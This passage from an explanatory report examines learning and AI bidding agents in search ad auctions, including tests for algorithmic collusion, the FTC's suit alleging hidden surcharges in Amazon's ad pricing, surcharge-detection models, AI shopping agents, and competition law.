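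The same method would suit the GSP auction. A researcher could give bidder 3 the plan "bid higher whenever bidder 2 does" and see whether bidder 2 lowers its bid to 1.2, or give bidder 3 a plan to bid its true value and see whether bidder 2 raises its bid again.

The absence of a collusive plan is much weaker evidence. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war, although prices were above the competitive level throughout the main experiment. Yin found that GPT-4o's explanations did not explicitly mention competitors' values or strategies. Yin could not tell whether the model left these out because they are irrelevant in a second-price auction or because it overlooked them.

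An agent's bid may not follow from its reasoning, so a researcher who reads a plan to bid 1.6 still has to check what the agent bid. Khaleti and colleagues found that models did not choose the best bid even after their own calculations had ranked it first. Part of the problem was how the researchers asked for the answer. On the AuctionNet prices, the weakest model initially closed 24 percent of the gap to the calculator, but it closed 81 percent when the researchers marked the reasoning as finished before asking.

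## How far the results carry to real advertising markets

In the GSP simulations, the same few bidders compete repeatedly for the same page, and the seller always charges the price set by the payment rule. Neither condition is guaranteed on Google or Amazon. Some differences between the simulations and real markets would probably raise bids above their simulated levels, while others would lower them or could do either. If the seller departs from its stated payment rule, the simulated benchmarks may not apply.

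### What the simulations leave out

| Left out | Likely effect on bids | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Quality scores that change between searches | Higher | Low bidders sometimes win, so they learn what to bid |
| Budgets | Lower | Bidders hold back to make their money last |
| Return targets | Depends on the target | A loose target favors extra clicks over profit, and a strict one does the opposite |
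| One bid for many searches | Unclear | The bid wins some searches and loses others, but the bidder learns little about any one of them |
| Changing rivals | Higher | Fewer bidders lose every time, and agents can't adapt as closely to each other |
| Bidding software from the platform | Higher | The seller earns more when bids rise |
| Limited time to learn | Depends on where agents start | Agents stay close to their first bids |

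Fixed quality scores only rescale bids and values, as Edelman and colleagues showed, but real scores vary from search to search. That variation could change the outcome with revenue of 7.20, where bidder 2 bids 1.2 and bidder 3 earns nothing with any bid up to 1. Suppose that in one search out of ten, bidder 3's ad is an unusually good match, so its bid is multiplied by 1.5. A bid of 1 then counts as 1.5 and wins the lower slot at 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.80 per click, a gain of 0.20. A bid of 0.6 still loses, so bidder 3 now has a reason to bid its value of 1. Relevance can matter a great deal in practice. Amazon reports that about 92 percent of the Sponsored Products ads it selected in 2024 did not have the highest bid.

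Return targets could also break up this outcome. Suppose bidder 2's software buys as many clicks as it can, provided they cost no more on average than they are worth. It would outbid bidder 1 and take the upper slot at 1.80 per click. Its profit would fall from 2.80 to 1.00, but its clicks would rise from 2 to 5. If the advertiser instead required 2 dollars of value for every dollar spent, the software could pay at most 1 per click and would stay in the lower slot.

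Learning time is a serious obstacle for agents that start untrained. Amazon's data service for automated bidding tools reports results once an hour. Software that revised its bid after each report would need about 1,700 years to make the 15 million revisions in the longest simulations. In the running example, agents that have learned nothing bring in about 9.7, so a market of slow learners might look competitive. Training in a simulator, as Alibaba did, removes the delay, but the agents then adapt to simulated rivals instead of each other.

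### A more realistic auction

Chen, Nabi and Siniscalchi (2023) add several of the missing features at once in *Advancing Ad Auction Realism*. All three worked at Amazon Ads. In their model, each round has a new search, and each bidder's value may change. Bidders choose a bid and the kinds of search to target, but they don't know which search will come or who they will bid against. The model has only one ad slot and no budgets or return targets.

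The bidders use either Hedge, which calculates what every option would have earned, or EXP3-IX, a version of Exp3 that learns only from the reward it receives. The researchers first tested both with a single kind of search, where ten bidders drew new values between 0 and 1 each round. With these values, truthful bidding in a second-price auction would bring average revenue of 0.82. Hedge brought 0.83 and EXP3-IX brought 0.77. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' earlier finding that changing values help agents learn to bid truthfully. Bidders with low values still bid too little, probably because they seldom won.

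The results were less reassuring with three bidders and two kinds of search. The researchers compared three payment rules, including a second-price auction with a soft floor of 0.65. With a soft floor, the highest bidder still wins if its bid is below the floor, but it pays its own bid. If only the highest bid is above the floor, the winner pays the floor.

| Payment rule | Revenue with EXP3-IX | Revenue with Hedge |
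|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.083 | 0.069 |
| Second-price | 0.051 | 0.086 |
| Second-price with soft floor | 0.081 | 0.074 |

In the second-price auction, the seller earned the most when the agents used Hedge and the least when they used EXP3-IX. The EXP3-IX agents' bids were still widely scattered after a million rounds. Each agent had three possible types and 84 combinations of bid and target, so it could try each combination only about 4,000 times on average for each type. Slow learning is therefore a more likely explanation than collusion for revenue of 0.051 where 0.086 was possible, though an observer who saw that shortfall might suspect collusion.

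Chen and colleagues conclude that soft floors can raise revenue even when all bidders are drawn from the same population, which they take as some support for a common industry practice. But with Hedge, the soft floor earned less than the plain second-price auction. They also chose the values and click rates to illustrate their point, so the figures are not estimates of how large the effect would be in a real market.

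### Do real advertisers bid like these learners?

Chen and colleagues also applied Hedge to bids from a large e-commerce site. They first assumed that each advertiser's value equaled its bid, ran the algorithm, and adjusted the values until the simulated bids resembled the real ones. The value estimates settled within a few repetitions. Regret-minimizing learning can therefore reproduce real bids, but this is a weak test because the researchers chose the values to fit those bids. The estimates also depend on the assumed payment rule, since agents bid further below their values in a first-price auction than in a second-price one.

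*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) takes a similar approach to GSP auctions, using data from Microsoft's search ads. It estimates advertisers' values by assuming that the advertisers have low regret, a weaker assumption than equilibrium. Such work makes no-regret learning a reasonable model of advertisers, but it can't show that they compete, because all three bidders in the 7.20 outcome have zero regret and their bids would fit the model too.

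Amazon describes a more direct observation, in which competitors' average bids on certain keywords fell from $15.96 to $2.74 after one advertiser stopped bidding on them. Truthful bidders would not have changed their bids, and competitive GSP bidders would probably have lowered theirs by less. In the running example, bidder 2's benchmark bid would fall from 1.6 to 1.2 if bidder 3 left, a drop of 25 percent compared with 83 percent on Amazon. A large drop is easier to explain if winners usually pay their own bids, because they then save money by lowering their bids as soon as a strong rival leaves. Amazon gives few details of the study, so other explanations are possible.

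### The case against Amazon

On August 31, 2026, the FTC and 22 states sued Amazon in federal court in Washington State over whether winning advertisers paid their own bids. They allege that Amazon told advertisers for years that a winner pays one cent more than the next-highest bid, but that from 2019 it added an undisclosed surcharge to the price.

According to the complaint summarized in PPC Land's *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon*, Amazon first ranks the ads and calculates the ordinary GSP price. It then calculates a soft reserve price and can raise the charge to that level, but not above the winner's bid. Unlike an ordinary reserve price, a soft reserve excludes no bidders and changes only what the winner pays.

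According to the complaint, advertisers paid exactly their own bid for 4 percent of clicks on Sponsored Products ads in a five-week period in autumn 2020, and for about 80 percent in 2024. These shares don't show how much extra advertisers paid. The average surcharge was redacted from the public complaint, but Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%* reports newly revealed allegations that Amazon secretly raised prices by as much as 250 percent to increase its worldwide revenue by $87 million.

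Amazon denies misleading or harming advertisers. It says that soft reserves reflect what a placement is worth, that since 2018 its campaign page has described a bid as the maximum charge, and that few people saw the outdated training materials cited in the complaint. Its main economic argument is that advertisers respond to what they pay and how much they sell, regardless of what they have read about the auction.

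Amazon also estimates that its auction saved advertisers more than $8 billion from 2021 to 2025, compared with one that ranks ads by bid alone. The complaint, as PPC Land points out, compares the final charge with the GSP price that the same auction had already calculated. Both comparisons could be correct, but the second is the relevant one for judging whether Amazon charged the price it had described.

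Some of Amazon's figures fit the allegation. Amazon says the average winning bid fell by half from 2019 to 2024, while the average price per click kept pace with inflation. Winners must therefore have paid a much larger share of their bids by 2024. The fall in bids would also support Amazon's argument that advertisers adjust if higher charges had caused it, but Amazon attributes it to its relevance ranking, which lets lower bidders win.

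More evidence about advertisers' reactions may exist. According to the complaint, an Amazon research paper on how advertisers respond to changes in auction pricing appeared in September 2024, and a manager at the company withdrew it shortly afterward.

The case was still pending on October 22, 2026, according to *Ad auction averages can hide how prices are set, research shows* (Nordqvist, 2026). The FTC is asking for a permanent injunction, and the states also want refunds and civil penalties.

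### When repeated bidding reveals a surcharge

Gans (2026), in *Soft Reserves, Learning and Bid Adjustment in Advertising Auctions*, shows that whether an advertiser that bids thousands of times would notice a surcharge depends on what the platform reports. His model is theoretical, and he takes the alleged rule as given without judging whether Amazon used it. He has consulted for Amazon on unrelated matters.

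Suppose an advertiser bids 10 in 100 auctions and wins 50. The seller charges the second price for half of those wins and the full 10 for the other half. The advertiser's report shows only that it won half the auctions at an average price of 7.90. A genuine second-price auction with stronger rivals would produce the same report, so an advertiser that trusts the seller's description and always bids its value will never discover the surcharge.

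The table shows what happens if the advertiser lowers its bid to 8 and its rivals don't change theirs.

| | Bid of 10 | Bid of 8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total cost in an honest second-price auction | 290 | 200 | 90 |
| Total cost with the surcharge | 395 | 260 | 135 |

In the honest auction, the 10 extra wins cost 9 each. They can't cost more than 10 each, because the advertiser wins them only when the highest rival bid is between 8 and 10. With the surcharge they cost 13.50 each, more than the advertiser's bid, because the higher bid also raises the price of auctions the advertiser would have won anyway. Gans says such records of incremental cost could distinguish the two rules.

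Advertisers that suspect nothing have little reason to run this test. Gans considers an advertiser that thinks a surcharge is unlikely and chooses each bid to maximize its current profit. It lowers its bid by an amount at most proportional to its suspicion, and such a small change reveals very little. The number of auctions it needs before it thinks a surcharge is more likely than not is at least inversely proportional to its initial suspicion. This minimum is ten times as large for an initial suspicion of 1 percent as for one of 10 percent. The advertiser eventually learns the truth, but if rivals sometimes bid above its value, its expected losses grow without limit.

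The platform could solve most of this problem by marking in its report each win for which the charge equaled the bid. The first mark would expose the surcharge, provided the advertiser rules out exact ties with a rival. Even an advertiser that starts with only a slight suspicion would then have a limited expected loss, however long the campaign lasts. The mark does not reveal any rival's bid, so a platform could provide it without giving agents the data that lowered revenue to 7.20 in the simulations. Nordqvist cautions that real ties, changing competition and relevance adjustments would make a single mark less conclusive than in the model.

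The complaint describes reports that are closer to the uninformative kind. Amazon combines results by keyword and doesn't itemize charges by click. It also offers automatic bidding strategies that can raise a bid by up to 900 percent for some placements, so an advertiser may not know what it bid. An internal memo quoted in the complaint predicted that advertisers would not lower their bids because they "do not have visibility into the behavior of individual auctions."

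According to the complaint, advertisers did notice when Amazon suddenly loosened its limit on surcharges in December 2021, and more than twenty agencies and advertisers complained within days. Some agencies said that prices for brand-name searches looked close to first-price. This fits the arithmetic above, since a large change over a few days is much easier to detect than a constant surcharge. It doesn't show that the same advertisers would have noticed a gradual increase.

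### Testing bidders under the wrong payment rule

A hidden surcharge affects asynchronous and synchronous learners differently. Suppose the seller in the running example secretly charges every winner its own bid. If everybody bids truthfully, bidder 1 pays 3 per click and earns nothing. By bidding 2.2, it would keep the upper slot and earn 5 × 0.80 = 4. An asynchronous Q-learner can discover this because it learns from its actual reward and doesn't need to know the rule. A synchronous learner that relies on the published GSP rule would calculate a reward of 5 for both bids, so it would have no reason to bid less. Knowing the rule helps synchronous agents learn faster, but it can mislead them if the seller doesn't follow it.

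Researchers who analyze bids under the stated payment rule can also mistake a sensible response to the real rule for collusion. Suppose they observe bids of 1.8, 1.2 and 0.6. Under the GSP rule, these bids bring in 7.20, below the benchmark of 10. But if the seller charges winners their own bids, it collects 5 × 1.8 + 2 × 1.2 = 11.40. The incentive check also gives a different result. Bidder 1 has nothing to gain by changing its bid under GSP, but if it pays its own bid, it can save money by bidding 1.4 and still keep its slot.

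A field test should therefore compare actual charges with the generalized second-price rule before classifying any bids. Where rivals' bids are private, an advertiser can randomly vary its own bid over short periods and check whether extra clicks ever cost more each than its bid.

The surcharge may not bring the seller a lasting gain. Gans notes that when all advertisers are alike and know the rule, they lower their bids until a soft reserve raises no more revenue than an ordinary second-price auction. Chen and colleagues found the same in their simulations with one kind of search. The extra revenue comes from advertisers that have not adjusted their bids. While only some have adjusted, ads can end up in the wrong places. Disclosing the surcharge returns money to advertisers, but in the model only removing it also guarantees that the right ads win.

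### Who gains when bids fall

In the simulations, lower bids only move money from the seller to the advertisers. Real advertisers also set prices for their products, so lower bids may affect shoppers too. Take the lamp shop from the first example, where one visitor in ten buys. At the competitive benchmark, the shop pays 1.60 dollars per click, or 16 dollars of advertising for each lamp sold. In the 7.20 outcome, it pays 1.20 dollars per click, or 12 dollars per lamp. Because each additional sale costs less to obtain, the shop may profit from cutting its price to sell more.

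*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* finds that this effect can be stronger than the tendency of learning agents to raise prices. In its main simulations, two Q-learning sellers each choose a product price and a bid for one sponsored position. Some shoppers look only at the top of the page because searching further takes time or effort. When searching takes a lot of time or effort, competing sellers bid high for the top position and pass the expense on to shoppers. The learning agents keep their bids low and charge less than competing sellers would. When shoppers compare more products, the incentive to keep prices high can outweigh the effect of low bids, and shoppers may be worse off.

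The platform can gain as well, because it takes a commission on every sale and lower prices increase sales. In this model, it benefits from raising the commission but not from raising the reserve price for ads, because the agents respond to a higher reserve price by coordinating on even lower bids. The model uses a first-price auction. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* says this is probably not crucial, but low GSP bids can arise for reasons that don't exist in a first-price auction.

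The study also looks for the effect on Amazon.com, using more than 2,000 search keywords and about 2 million products. It estimates search costs from how sales change with a product's position on the page, and infers the use of pricing algorithms from how sellers' prices move together over time. Prices were lower than otherwise expected where both search costs and estimated algorithm use were high, as the model predicts. The evidence is indirect because the researchers did not observe which sellers used algorithms, and prices can also move together for other reasons, such as shared costs.

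If lower ad costs reduce prices, higher ad costs should raise them. The FTC says advertisers largely passed Amazon's surcharges on to consumers. Amazon replies that the complaint contains no evidence of higher consumer prices and that the FTC's damages model assumes no costs were passed on.

### When AI agents do the shopping

Shoppers may increasingly leave the search to an AI agent, which would change what an ad slot is worth. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* simulates a platform and six sellers that learn to influence such an agent. The platform decides how heavily its ranking weighs bids against quality, and controls badges and decoy products. Sellers choose their bids and how aggressively to write their product descriptions. The shopping agent follows a fixed formula that favors products near the top of the list, with biases set to match published tests of language models.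 In one such test, Claude Sonnet 4 chose products from the top half of a list 77 percent of the time.

The researcher measured consumer surplus, here the quality of the chosen product minus its price, over 100 runs for each condition.

| Who learns | Consumer surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, with ranking by quality | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
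| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The platform learns to give bids a large weight, which moves worse products to the positions the shopping agent favors. Sellers' persuasive descriptions work better in those positions. When the platform ranks by quality, better sellers can afford more persuasion, so their persuasion helps shoppers find good products. In a separate test with fixed rankings, sellers' learning helped shoppers even when bids had two-thirds of the weight, and harmed them only when quality had no weight.

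The platform and sellers don't need to agree on anything, since each profits from the same biases in the shopping agent. But the harm disappears when those biases are removed from the model. Newer shopping agents may behave differently from the 2025 models used to set the biases.

If shopping agents strongly prefer the first position, clicks would fall more steeply down the page. In the GSP simulation with clicks of 100, 3 and 1, almost all revenue depended on the second-highest bid, and hiding rivals' bids made the largest difference. Shopping agents could therefore make the seller's revenue more sensitive to how one or two bidders learn.

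### Agents that buy the ads

Automated bidding is already routine in search advertising. Feedvisor and Profasee sell tools that optimize a seller's prices and ads together, the combination studied in the e-commerce simulations. AI agents that plan and buy whole campaigns are newer. *AI agents now buy media, so agencies are metering them* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the advertising agency Rise has used such agents for a supermarket client since June 2026. PubMatic, which runs an ad-trading platform, counted more than 80 autonomous campaigns and over 4,000 direct deals by August. A small wellness brand said that a television campaign that AI planned and bought returned five times its cost.

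These examples mostly concern streaming television and ads on other websites, not GSP search auctions. The agents also work under restrictions that the simulated bidders don't have. PubMatic's system limits them to approved ad space and requires human approval for decisions beyond their authority. Such limits make it hard to explore by placing millions of random bids, so these agents would have to rely mainly on earlier data or on their underlying models' training.

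The same controls could make real agents easier to study. PubMatic's audit log records every change an agent makes and when. With logs like this from several advertisers, a researcher could check whether one agent raises its bid after another does, as bidder 3 did when the researchers forced bidder 2 to bid more.

### What competition law covers

Competition law deals mainly with agreements. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade, whether buyers agree to bid low or sellers agree to charge more. Firms that adapt to each other without an agreement generally don't violate it. The European Union's rule also covers looser forms of coordination, called "concerted practices", but still allows firms to respond independently to their rivals.

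*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* quotes the FTC's warning that "Price fixing by algorithm is still price fixing". The warning clearly applies to competitors who use software to carry out an agreement, but it is much harder to apply to agents that learn low bids independently. A case based on the 7.20 outcome would be especially weak because that outcome is a one-shot equilibrium, so each bidder's conduct makes sense without any understanding with the others.

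The Amazon case doesn't test these limits. Although Law360 calls it an antitrust fight, the plaintiffs rely on consumer-protection law, including the ban on deceptive practices in Section 5 of the FTC Act. The court will have to consider what Amazon told advertisers about its prices, not whether advertisers' bids were too low.

Independent learning would be a weaker defense if competing advertisers chose the same bidding program because they knew it would hold down all their bids, or if the program shared their private data. A court could then find an agreement based on how they adopted the software, even if its code contained no instruction to collude.
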